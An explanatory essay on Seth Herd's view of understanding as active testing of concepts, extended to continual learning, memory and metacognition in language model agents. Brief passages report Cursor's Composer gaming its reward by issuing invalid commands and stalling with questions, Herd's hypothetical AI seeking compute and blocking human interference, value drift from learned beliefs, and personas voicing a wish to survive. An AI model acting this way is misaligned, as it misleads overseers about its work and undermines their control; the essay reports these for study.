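# Seth Herd's "Sapience, understanding, and AGI": the cognitive capacities that language models lack

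## The 2023 post and its account of understanding

*Sapience, understanding, and "AGI"* is an essay by Seth Herd, a computational cognitive neuroscientist who now works on AI alignment, the study of how to make the goals of advanced AI fit with those of humanity. Herd had posted it by 24 November 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the risks of AI. His central claim is that understanding is an activity in which people test their grasp of an idea and repair it where it fails. He thought that the language models of the time did not do this, and that an AI that did would be more capable and more dangerous than the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) suggests.

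A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of writing. Developers then usually train it further to answer questions, reason and act. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed once people start using the model. Everything specific to the current task (the user's question, a document, the model's own earlier output) has to fit in the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time.

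On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. For work with many steps, developers write a scaffold, a program that calls the model repeatedly, feeds the results back in, and connects it to tools and stored notes. A language model agent is the model and scaffold together, pursuing a goal over many steps. Herd also calls this a "language model cognitive architecture", and in the LessWrong entry *Language model cognitive architecture* (2024) he describes the model as a sort of "cognitive engine", with other components providing what it lacks. AGI has no settled meaning. Most people who use the term mean AI that is capable in many domains, but they disagree about what else AGI requires.

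The phrase "cognitive architecture" comes from Herd's old field. He joined Randy O'Reilly's laboratory as a doctoral student in 1999 and stayed until 2022, working on neural network models of attention, memory and decision-making in the brain. His LessWrong profile now lists him as a research fellow at the Astera Institute. In *My research agenda and work* (2026), he describes a 2013 paper on "strategic cognitive sequencing", which presents a collection of small models of how brain systems might select a useful next thought. The 2023 essay's account of understanding seems to apply this work to language models, although Herd admits there that he doesn't know exactly how the brain does it.

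Herd wants to show that the term "AGI" confuses discussions of existential risk, and to argue that humanlike understanding is powerful, achievable in machines and dangerous. His third aim, which he calls "last and least", is to offer "sapience" as a name for the capacities that he thinks come with such understanding.

Herd's later posts treat these capacities separately. In *"Real AGI"* (2024) he listed reasoning, reflection, autonomy and learning as separate requirements. He wrote about memory in April 2025. *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* (2026) covers the control of one's own thinking, and a series he co-wrote in June 2026 covers learning during use. By November 2025 he was calling the 2023 post out of date.

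### Testing and repairing a concept

Herd starts from the ordinary word "understanding." He grants that using a term correctly might be evidence of "an understanding" of it, but he takes "understanding" to be primarily a verb. For example, someone who says they understand a faucet has perhaps pictured the handle moving and the mechanism inside letting the water through.

Herd's main example is a person who has just heard about the platypus. This person first needs a reason to ask "do I understand this?", because checking takes time and people don't check without one. The reason could be curiosity, wanting to show the speaker that the explanation got through, or expecting to meet the animal. The reason also determines how much the person needs to understand. A hunter needs to know whether a platypus is edible and whether it is dangerous, while someone making conversation can get by on much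 less.

Next the listener imagines the animal doing whatever matters for the purpose. If the speaker mentioned webbed feet, it probably swims. To picture hunting it, or being hunted by it, the listener has to give it a size, and may then notice that the speaker didn't mention one. The speaker also didn't say whether the animal is alive today or prehistoric. So the simulation is useful even before it produces a contradiction, because it reveals gaps in the description that the listener hadn't noticed.

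Suppose the listener fills the gap with a bad guess and pictures the platypus as a giant, poisonous, swimming animal. This looks odd to the listener, because such an animal would be famous and they have never heard of it. Nothing in the description was false. The listener introduced the mistake, and detects it using knowledge about themselves (what they would have heard of by now) rather than knowledge of zoology.

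Herd's other misfit is a furred animal that lays eggs. Here the description is correct, and the listener's rule about mammals needs an exception. Because the check shows that something is wrong but not what, Herd describes more than one way to fix the problem. The listener can change an assumption and run the simulation again. If they imagine a smaller platypus, its obscurity is no longer surprising. They can also ask a question or look something up, which is probably the only way to settle whether a mammal can lay eggs. The listener continues until the concept is good enough for its original purpose, or until more checking isn't worth the time.

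### Scripted prompts, and what overtook them

In a footnote to the 2023 post, Herd argued that language models already had the parts of this process, at least in limited form. They could write out a simulation in words and judge whether several statements were consistent, but they had nothing to organise these abilities into a sequence. He proposed a hard-coded decision tree that would use scripted prompts to evaluate its branches, and guessed that models one or two generations later might be good enough to make it work.

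For the platypus, a scaffold of this kind might use a program to order the steps and leave all the judgement to the model. The first prompt gives the model its purpose and tells it to describe the animal in a relevant scene. The second shows the model that scene and asks whether anything in it conflicts with other knowledge or had to be made up. If a fact is missing, the program runs a web search and pastes the result into the context window. If there is a conflict, it asks for a different assumption and returns to the first prompt. If the model finds nothing wrong, the program stops.

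The idea goes back to *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, which Herd published in April 2023, when AutoGPT, an early scaffold, was new. A user typed in a goal, and AutoGPT used a scripted prompt to break it into subgoals. The model worked on one subgoal, a further call checked whether the attempt had succeeded, and the program tried again or moved on. Herd thought models needed this help because a model by itself made each decision in a single pass through the network and could not recognise when a decision deserved more thought. He also sketched a numerical rule. If expected reward minus risk plus time pressure came to less than 5, the program should project the outcome again; once time pressure passed 10, it should return to the parent goal and make another plan. He conceded that this might sound "insanely arbitrary", but added that people have always made important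 decisions this way.

AutoGPT and similar systems did not quickly become useful, and Herd's 2026 research summary calls his early work on scaffolds "largely wrong about speed and ordering". Reasoning models became useful first. Their developers use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The model writes out long workings on problems with checkable answers, and training makes the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely. If rechecking an assumption raises the score, the model comes to do it more often without anyone scripting that step. In *Human-like metacognitive skills*, Herd says that earlier scaffolds for particular thinking strategies have "largely been eclipsed" by these models.

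The models' written reasoning is full of the word "wait". In the comments under that post, Herd compares it to the brain mechanism that stops an action so a person can reconsider. He also complains that models too readily accept their second line of thought, even when it is worse than the first.

So the footnote was about right on the ingredients but wrong about where the sequencing would be implemented, which turned out to be mostly in the weights. This matters little for the theory of understanding, which doesn't require a script, but it makes the claim that LLMs lack the active process out of date. A reasoning model that writes out a case, finds a conflict and revises an assumption goes through at least the outward steps that Herd described, though unevenly.

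### Does understanding bring self-awareness and agency?

Herd argues that because the process works on almost any subject, a system that has it can apply it to its own thinking and to its place in the world. This gives the system self-awareness and awareness of context. Since the process is directed at a goal, better understanding, it also suggests a level of agency. He suspects that these abilities are so closely related that an AGI with only some of them would be harder to build than one with all of them.

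Herd means agency "at least in the functional sense" of working toward better understanding, so he is talking about what a system can do, not whether it feels anything. In another footnote, he rejects "artificial sentience" as a name because people associate sentience with feelings and moral worth.

Even with that qualifier, the inference from generality to self-awareness is too quick. A general system can study itself, but that doesn't mean it can observe its own processing. An LLM can read research on LLMs, review its past errors, and form and test an account of its weaknesses, much as a person can learn about the visual cortex from a textbook without being able to watch their own at work.

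Some of the best evidence for this gap is in Herd's own later writing. *Human-like metacognitive skills* rests on the idea that people's skills for managing their thoughts have become automatic and so mostly invisible to them, just as an expert skier can't name most of the skills that skiing involves. Humans are his model case of active understanding, and on his account they don't know how they do it. He also cites Zhang and colleagues (2025), who trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of reasoning models and found signals that tracked whether an answer was correct. Herd reads this and related work as evidence that language models carry such signals but make only weak use of them. A researcher with a classifier could therefore learn something about an answer's reliability that the model's behaviour hardly reflected.

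A second difficulty comes from inside the theory. If nobody tests a concept without a reason, a system needs a reason to examine itself, and a system whose tasks never involve its own nature could have the capacity for self-awareness but very little actual self-awareness. Herd could answer that long tasks supply the reason, since an agent planning a week of work does better if it has an accurate picture of its usual mistakes, the space left in its context window and the people who will check the result. That seems right, but it would mean that self-awareness comes from demanding goals, with understanding as the means.

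A system that investigates the platypus until it has an adequate answer has a goal only for that long. The agency that worries people who study AI risk involves goals that persist and shape what the system does next. Herd makes nearly the same distinction in a reply to a reader beneath the 2023 post. He writes that some AI just answers a question, such as how a city could be better designed, while other AI has the goal of designing a better city. The second kind concerns him because the very best design would require as much computing power as possible, and perhaps keeping humans from interfering. But a system of the first kind might test and repair its ideas about traffic and drainage a thousand times, deliver its report and stop, without the testing turning it into the second kind.

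In many agents, the lasting goal comes from the scaffold. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini describe language agents whose goals are stored as human-readable text. Herd notes that coding scaffolds keep lists of plans and subgoals and periodically put the current ones back into the prompt. If someone deletes the list, the agent loses its project, but the model can still check its grasp of a concept just as well. Training could also leave lasting goals in the weights, where they would be much harder to remove, but those goals would result from the training and not from understanding.

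A weaker link to agency survives. In *"Real AGI"* Herd writes that full generality "almost requires" goal-directed autonomy, partly because a system has to go out and gather useful new information. He is right to say "almost". A system that is good at choosing what to find out next already has much of what it needs to pursue a longer project, and somebody only has to give it one. In 2023 he allowed that AGI without agency might come first, and expected developers to add the agency quickly. That prediction about engineering and incentives holds up better than the claim about what understanding implies.

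### Whether competent use is already understanding

Herd concedes that language models can use concepts "remarkably effectively" without any humanlike process of testing them, and that there are probably other paths to adequate functional understanding. A reader might then wonder why the testing should be called understanding.

Some philosophers would say that understanding a word doesn't depend on what is going on in the head. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), trace one version of this view to Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. Extended to understanding, the idea is that a person understands "bottle" when they can use the word appropriately in different contexts. Cappelen and Dever go further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They hold that sophisticated LLMs are full cognitive agents with understanding, beliefs, desires and intentions.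 They start from what the models visibly do. They refuse to start from the low-level computation, which is where people start when they call a model "just" a text predictor. They reason that a model answers questions, that answering implies knowledge, and that knowledge implies belief.

If they are right, active understanding is a way of getting or improving something that a competent user already has. Ordinary speech gives them some support, because a fluent speaker who asks for a bottle does not first examine and test the concept. Calling understanding "primarily a verb" therefore looks like an overstatement.

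Others think that competent use shows much less. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view of Goddu and colleagues that current LLMs produce language without a grounded grasp of meaning or truth. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points to systems that answer a question perfectly in one wording but do poorly when it is reworded. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential kind that humans have. Herd's account requires more than good answers, though not a body or experience.

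A thought experiment from Chen and colleagues helps show the difference. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of measurements and scores 83 percent on a test. The other computes *d* = ½*gt*², which ignores air resistance, and scores 76 percent. If understanding is just the test score, the program with the table understands better. People who judge understanding by what is inside the program will prefer the equation, because it represents how distance depends on time. Those who judge it by ability may also prefer the equation, because it works for times that aren't in the table.

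By Herd's standard, neither program understands falling. The equation is wrong on about a quarter of the test, and the program neither detects these errors nor connects them with air resistance. A physics student with those results would look for the missing term. But noticing and fixing such errors is also an ability, and researchers can test for it by giving a system a concept with an unmentioned gap or error and seeing whether the system finds and repairs it. A philosopher who thinks that understanding is use could accept this as a useful further skill but deny that understanding requires it.

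## Episodic memory and continual learning

A reasoning model may find and correct a mistake in its grasp of a concept, but the correction is lost when the session ends because the model's weights haven't changed. The 2023 essay mentions memory only in a footnote. Herd covered it in more depth in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), where "memory" means any learning that happens while people are using a system and lasts beyond a single session. Researchers usually call this continual learning.

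The United Nations University's *The Missing Layer Between AI Coding Agents and Institutional Knowledge* describes a memory problem familiar to people who work with coding agents. A developer tells an agent that a manager vetoed a certain design six months ago. The agent apologises and does good work, but a week later, in a new session, it proposes the same design.

### Four kinds of learning

In draft notes, Herd lists at least four kinds of human learning and gives each a counterpart in a language model agent.

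Working memory holds what a person is thinking about now, and its rough counterpart in a language model is the context window. Herd thinks that both can hold a lot, but that people and models have similar trouble retrieving the right item when there are many.

Episodic memory stores particular experiences after a single exposure. In the brain, the hippocampus keeps compact pointers to patterns of activity elsewhere and uses them to approximately restore those patterns. An agent's scaffold can do something similar by saving passages of text, each with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Later the scaffold searches for passages whose numbers are close to those of the current situation and pastes them into the context window, which is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Herd considered the existing versions much worse than human episodic memory.

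Semantic and habit learning is slower. People pick up general facts and routines through repetition, often without remembering any one occasion. For an agent, this would mean continuing to train the weights on examples from deployment, perhaps by adding every user correction to the next training set. People and machines also learn through reinforcement which actions and situations lead to reward, and an agent could keep learning this way through further training on users' feedback.

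The 2025 post has a shorter list: managing the context window, RAG, and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) for both facts and skills. Herd knew of no agent at the time with the kind of long-term memory he meant. The parts existed, but developers decided what went into them because agents were too incompetent to direct their own learning. That has changed somewhat. Coding agents now write notes for later sessions, and *Memory and dreaming for self-learning agents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a process called "dreaming" that checks and enriches an agent's notes between sessions.

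### The worker who can't form new memories

To show why the gap matters for work, Herd compares an LLM to a person with dense anterograde amnesia, who keeps old knowledge and skills but can't form new memories of events. The condition is rare because it requires damage to the medial temporal lobe on both sides of an otherwise intact brain. When Herd studied it, most of the clinical literature was about two patients.

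A person with such amnesia could do simple office work from written instructions. But even in data entry, an ordinary worker notices which errors keep coming up and needs to be told only once that two fields are easy to reverse. The amnesic's supervisor has the frustrating job of putting every such lesson into the instructions. Herd reports that developers who build agents this way find it maddening too.

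Memory also saves money. If an agent has used a lot of computing power to work something out, its owner doesn't want to pay for that again or risk the agent failing the next time. People also rely on episodic memory to organise long projects, where they have to know which parts they have finished and which parts depend on others. In a comment under the post, Herd calls the lack of episodic memory the primary reason that LLMs have weaknesses people don't. The other reason he gives is LLMs' poorly developed skills for managing thought.

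A language model differs from a person with dense amnesia in two ways. Herd points out in his notes that even a dense amnesic can use new knowledge after enough repetition, because slower learning still works in the rest of the brain. A model with frozen weights can't learn this way. But it can read hundreds of pages of instructions in seconds before every task, so good instructions help it much more than they would help the amnesic.

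### Where an agent can keep what it learns

Herd and six co-authors gave a more careful definition in June 2026. Subramani, Arike and colleagues, in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, count an agent as a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. (The full list is Rohan Subramani, Rauno Arike, Owen Terry, Achu Menon, Zhijing Jin, Francis Rhys Ward and Herd.) By that test many existing agents qualify. An agent is an *effective* continual learner to the extent that it

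- undergoes such updates constantly,
- learns useful knowledge and abilities from them efficiently, and
- does not catastrophically forget what it could already do.

"Persistent" here means the update isn't lost later, such as when someone opens a new session. Forgetting means a new update overwrites an old ability. One reader objected that people also forget and are still generally intelligent. That is true, but the definition describes a scale, and people aren't at the top of it.

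The sequence lists five parts of an agent where an update can be stored. Suppose a coding agent runs a company's tests and dozens fail. It spends an hour searching the wrong parts of the code before finding that the tests need a database, which a setup script has to start. It runs the script and the tests pass. The next morning, in a new session, the same tests fail.

| Where the lesson goes | What is different the next morning |
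|---|---|
| Context window | The session opens with a transcript or summary of the previous day's work. |
| Memory bank | A file contains the line "run the setup script before testing". |
| Scaffold | The program around the model runs the script at the start of every session. |
| Tools | The agent has a new test command that starts the database itself. |
| Weights | The model is more inclined to look for a missing service when many tests fail at once. |

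A new tool is probably the best fix for this fault, since the agent then has nothing to remember. But many lessons can't be turned into a command, and for those the choice is usually between writing a note and changing the weights.

A note can fail at several points. At the end of a successful session, the agent has to realise that it now knows something a fresh instance won't. If the note mentions timeouts and today's error message is "connection refused", the search may not find it. If the team has since replaced the database, the note will mislead the agent. Even a note that works helps only with this one project. The more valuable lesson, to check the environment before blaming the code, is hard to write down in a way that brings it up at the right moment.

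Training could turn that lesson into a habit. But a person or program would have to convert the session into training data, and most of the transcript is an hour of wrong guesses that training might also reinforce. One success is very little data, and if the developer trains on it hard enough to change the model's behaviour, the model may start looking for missing databases in projects that don't use one. Mistakes are also harder to undo. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a developer can delete a harmful document from a memory store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

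### Catastrophic forgetting

A bigger obstacle to routine weight updates is that they can destroy unrelated abilities. A neural network spreads what it has learned across shared weights, so adjusting them for one purpose affects others. *Disentangled Continual Learning* (2023) attributes this catastrophic forgetting to updates that optimize only for the current task.

A little calculus shows how this happens. Let *L*ₙ be the model's error on the new material and *L*ₒ its error on the old. A training step changes the weights by −*η*∇*L*ₙ, where *η* is a small positive number and the gradient ∇*L*ₙ points in the direction that increases *L*ₙ fastest. To a first approximation, this changes the old error by −*η* (∇*L*ₒ · ∇*L*ₙ). If the two gradients point roughly the same way, the step reduces both errors. If they point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and the old error rises.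 Each step is computed without *L*ₒ, so training will continue to take steps that increase the old error.

In ordinary training, developers mix different kinds of material, so the model keeps practicing old tasks, which repairs the damage done by learning new ones. In deployment, experience comes in clumps, such as a week of one customer's tax software. Herd has suggested that people have the same problem, because they are always learning and their learning is clustered by topic, so it overwrites whatever they don't revisit. Important skills survive because people keep using them. The brain also has some protection. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes gradually.

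Developers can partly remedy catastrophic forgetting by mixing old data with the new, which takes computing power. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Transformer describes LoRA as good for small updates but not for large changes of skill. In 2025, Herd wrote that a technique called checkpoint regularization had "all but eliminated" catastrophic forgetting in fine-tuning. But in a later comment under *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, he described fine-tuning on selected experience as potentially cheap but "subject to large interference problems". The later view fits better with what companies do. According to the 2026 sequence, frontier systems haven't widely adopted weight updates from use because such updates damage existing abilities.

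Even if models stopped forgetting, it would often be unclear which parts of a session they should imitate, and hostile users could teach them bad behaviour.

One company, the code editor maker Cursor, retrains its coding model Composer on production data as often as every five hours, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Each cycle collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version and converts users' responses into reward signals. Cursor then adjusts all the weights, tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. In a live comparison on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

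These gains are modest and come from pooled experience. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is so noisy that progress requires large batches. In a batch that large, one team's trouble with a test database would have almost no effect on training. So Composer has something like the reinforcement learning Herd describes, shared by all users, but it still needs notes for one-shot memory of a particular event.

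### Learning that changes what an agent does with its goals

Cursor's loop also taught Composer unwanted behaviors. At first the company discarded examples with invalid tool commands, so Composer learned to issue such commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor found both problems and changed the reward.

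Herd's worry in the 2025 post is broader and doesn't depend on a faulty reward. New beliefs can change what an agent's goals mean in practice. He imagines an agent whose values are to be helpful, harmless and honest to people. It concludes that some AIs or animals count as people and stores that conclusion. The wording of its values hasn't changed, but it now applies them to those AIs or animals too. Something similar happens when a child learns where meat comes from and becomes a vegetarian.

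Such changes are hard to block because nothing marks a belief that shifts an agent's values as different from one about where to file reports. Herd had little evidence that these changes were already happening. He mentioned ChatGPT personas that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, but said he hadn't looked closely at the reports. He proposed an experiment that wouldn't need a competent agent, in which researchers would give a model an existing memory system, let it form beliefs in a text-based virtual world, and watch whether its values drift. In a later comment, he said he was "somewhat more optimistic" about aligning models that learn continually, though still not very optimistic.

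### How much current agents learn from experience

A high score on a series of tasks doesn't show that an agent learned anything along the way, because a strong model may have been able to do them all from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running each system twice. In one run it carries its experience from each problem to the next. In the other, it starts every problem fresh. The difference in reward is the gain, which they then divide by the room for improvement:

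normalised gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

If a system averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25 percent.

The benchmark has six domains: software engineering, monitoring of radio signals, disease forecasting, database queries, poker and sales forecasting. Each has a hidden structure that carries over between problems. In the database task, for example, the agent answers 40 questions about a database that has obscure column names and lists some prices in cents and others in dollars. It scores higher if it uses fewer exploratory queries. After question 20 the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

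The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and memory. The simplest keeps the full history in the context window. In the "notepad" version the model maintains its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, ACE maintains a playbook that it updates after each problem, and Claude Code and Codex are commercial coding agents that compress their history as it grows. These are some of the results, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

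| Memory system | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |

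The results only partly support Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that simply keeping the history beats dedicated memory systems. The full history beats the notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but the notepad is slightly ahead with Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 9.4 percent against 6.2. With GPT-5.4, the full history also beats ACE, but its gain is practically the same as Mem0's, and Mem0 is slightly ahead on the public leaderboard, at 22.4 percent against 18.9. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page, which carries the leaderboard, still listed the same 12 systems in late November 2026, so the results describe models that developers have since replaced.

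The best figure, 25 percent, also slightly understates the agents' ability. A perfect score in the database task would require the agent to answer every question without exploratory queries, even the first question, when an ideal learner would know nothing about the database. Claude Code learned a lot in this task, raising its total from about 8 points to 22 out of 40.

Results were weaker in software engineering. The agents fixed 19 bugs from two open-source projects and scored more points for using fewer steps. Mem0 gained about 3 points out of a possible 19. Gemini 3.1 Pro with its full history scored about 1.6 points lower than when it started fresh each time.

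Some failures were due more to poor judgement than to poor storage. One sales agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame and forecast no growth for five years. After the next score, it decided that it had underestimated demand and forecast growth of about 16 percent a year. Another agent had seen relevant evidence in earlier medical studies, but dismissed 28 of the 36 patient groups as belonging to a different study and gave them all the same estimate.

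### Are notes and long contexts enough?

None of the 12 systems updated its weights, so the benchmark can't show whether weight updates would have worked better. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe that the field now largely frames continual learning as a problem of managing context. Some people think managing context will be enough. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, expects that developers only need to "keep scaling systems" to get something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claims, more cautiously, that LLMs would have a transformational impact even without continual learning.

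Suppose a model has a context window of a million tokens and reserves half for the task at hand. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of permanent notes about each, the notes will fill the other half in 50 days. Most notes could be much shorter and point to longer documents on disk. By the time the space runs out, the developer may have released a better model that can read and compress the old notes.

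Agents also improve during a single long run. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) tracked five models on 134 tasks over 12 hours of interaction. The curve fitted to Claude Opus 4.8's average score rises from about 30 percent after one hour to about 51 percent after twelve, mostly in the first few hours. Some of the improvement may come from making more attempts, but an agent that uses the results of its earlier attempts is learning in at least a modest sense.

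The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks this leaves out the most important kind of learning. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. His standard for "real" continual learning is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself and updating its weights. He says no set of notes could substitute for the 20 years over which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert.

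Byrnes's main thought experiment is a model whose training data contains no linear algebra. Someone puts several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asks it to solve problems that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that it will fail. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. The model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which may be too few to work through all of these steps. It can write notes, but on the next pass it reads them "with fresh eyes" and the same weights, so Byrnes regards them as equivalent to more textbook text.

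A commenter under the post replied that written reasoning gets around the limit on layers. A model can work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to its own way of processing text, and use it as the starting point for the next idea. Reinforcement learning could train the model to write such explanations and to notice when one isn't helping. Byrnes answered that no explanation could convey eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra.

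Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes described it, so his prediction is untested. I expect the result to depend on how different the new idea is from anything in the weights.

The coding agent's lesson about the database uses only concepts the model already has, and one line of text can convey it. The same is true of much of what a new employee learns about a company. Byrnes's doubts are much more convincing for a new branch of mathematics, which requires concepts the model doesn't have.

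In the 2026 sequence, Subramani and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They count learning within a very long context as a form of continual learning, though a weaker one than weight updates that last indefinitely. They think major advances in AI may not need a breakthrough in continual learning. But they think some parts of effective continual learning probably require weight updates, because LLMs are bad at handling large amounts of interrelated material in the context window. They expect a mixture of methods.

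In the mixture they describe, the coding agent would first reason out why the tests failed and write a note. It would retrieve the note for the next few failures, and training would gradually build the habit into the weights, until the agent checked for missing services without looking anything up. Each stage depends on the agent having identified the right lesson, and the sequence treats getting agents to do that consistently as an unsolved problem.

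## Executive function and metacognition

An agent that finds a fault after an hour of wrong guesses still has to work out which part of that hour to learn from, which requires managing its own thinking. "Metacognition" is thinking about one's own thinking, such as noticing a doubt or deciding to check a step. "Executive function" is a broader term for the control of thought and action, and includes planning, switching between tasks and holding back a habitual response.

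In November 2025, Herd called the 2023 post out of date. He still thought of understanding as an active process, but he now believed that people learn it as a set of habits for examining a concept and comparing it with memories and other beliefs. That would explain why they can't easily list the skills involved. In early 2023 he had wanted a scaffold to supply the missing executive function. In his newer view, a model needs something more like years of practice in deciding what to think about next.

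### From strategy to habit

Herd uses a simple sum to explain how such habits form in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*. A person asked to add three and negative five can recall the answer or work it out, and both are ordinary cognitive skills. The thought "better double-check that logic before answering" is metacognition. A person who consistently has that thought when it is needed has a metacognitive skill.

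A metacognitive skill starts as a deliberate strategy and can become automatic with practice. A pupil who keeps losing marks over minus signs might decide to recheck every sum that contains one. After a few weeks, the pupil slows down at the sight of a minus sign, and a year later they may not remember ever having had a rule. These skills are hard to discuss or teach because nobody else can see the pupil decide to recheck a sum, whereas a coach can watch an athlete move.

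Much of the skill is knowing when to use a strategy. Most people can argue against a view they favour if someone tells them to, but doing it unprompted at the right moment is harder. Similarly, a language model can list good thinking habits on request, but this doesn't show that it will use them.

Herd expects models to learn to manage their reasoning less well than they learn language, because the training text contains less direct examples of it. Every sentence is an example of grammar, but reasoning is less visible in text, and how people manage their reasoning is the least visible. A published proof contains the steps that worked, but its author has usually cut the dead ends and the doubts that came up along the way. One reader suggested paying skilled people to think aloud while they work and recording a few billion hours of it. Herd liked the idea, and noted that psychologists have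 done very few think-aloud studies since the method went out of fashion.

### How people and models reason through a problem

Herd knew of only one study that directly compared the metacognition of people and reasoning models. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025) listed 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science. Five are metacognitive: judging what one knows, reading the situation, choosing a strategy, managing goals and evaluating progress. They marked where the 28 elements appeared in about 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models and in 54 records of people thinking aloud.

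One problem is whether dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares of a chessboard with two opposite corners missing. They can't, because every domino covers one square of each colour and the missing corners have the same colour. One person's spoken solution takes 166 tokens.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, used 7,632 tokens. Its reasoning wrongly treated colours as alternating along the diagonal between the corners. A square's colour depends on whether its row number plus its column number is odd or even. On that diagonal the two numbers are equal, so the sum is always even and the colour never changes. The reasoning later raised the possibility that the corners match. It reached the correct conclusion, that the task is impossible, but on the contradictory grounds that the colours were balanced and the row-plus-column sums were not. In the terms of the 2023 essay, the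 model found a misfit but didn't repair the concept. The annotators also saw models repeatedly recheck the same claims.

In a small set of hand-annotated traces, self-awareness was strongly present in 49 percent of the human traces and 19 percent of the models'. This supports Herd less than it seems to, because he guesses in a comment under his post that self-awareness makes up perhaps 1 to 10 percent of metacognition. In a revised version of the paper, people also talked about their own thinking more when they were failing. Metacognitive elements made up 25 percent of the human reasoning that led to wrong answers and 17 percent of the reasoning that led to right ones. Much of the difference came from remarks such as "I am not good at this type of problems."

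Another result in the revision fits Herd's view better. On open-ended problems such as dilemmas, people checked their reasoning about as much as on well-defined ones, and paid more attention to their goals and limits. Models checked their reasoning much less on the open-ended problems, where they could not recompute the answer.

Kargupta and colleagues then used prompts to try to elicit better reasoning. For each type of problem, they identified a sequence of elements typical of successful traces, turned it into written instructions and gave these to 15 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download). In the November 2025 version, average accuracy fell for six of the 15. DeepScaleR-1.5B lost about half of its accuracy, while Qwen3-14B gained more than a fifth. On design problems, the instructions reduced every model's accuracy to zero, and the researchers left those problems out of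 the results. The abstract reports an improvement of up to 66.7 percent, but that was one model's gain on diagnosis problems, and the same model got worse overall.

The revised version reports smaller effects. The five strongest models gained 5.3 percentage points on average and the five weakest lost 3.6. The strong models' largest gain was 18.8 points, on dilemmas.

Herd takes the original results as a sign that models have abilities they don't use. That seems right for the stronger models, at least when someone else has worked out the plan. But a model that can follow a good plan may still be poor at recognising when it needs one. The tests of guidance also left out R1 itself and the leading commercial models. By December 2026, all 15 models were at least a year old.

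### Large memory, weak control

Psychologists often measure executive function with short, dull tasks. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave several of these tasks to six models from 2024: two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2. The card-sorting figures below also include two vision models from the Qwen2.5 family.

| Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
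| Repeat a list of digits | 99–100% correct with 50 digits | usually manage about 7 digits |
| Repeat digits in reverse | 0–83% correct with 15 digits | usually manage about 5 digits |
| Remember numbers while checking sums | 92–99% | about 53% |
| Spot a match with the letter three back | 67–85% | about 75% |
| Sort cards by a hidden rule that changes | 12–41% | 77% |
| Identify a middle letter among conflicting ones | 40–60% | 93–96% |

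The models easily beat people on tasks that only required holding information. Their lead shrank or vanished when they also had to update that information, and they did worst on the two tests of control.

In the card task, the player sorts cards by number, colour or shape, and learns after each one only whether the choice was right. The rule changes without warning after 10 to 15 cards. Most of the models did no better than picking one of the three rules at random for each card, which would get about a third right.

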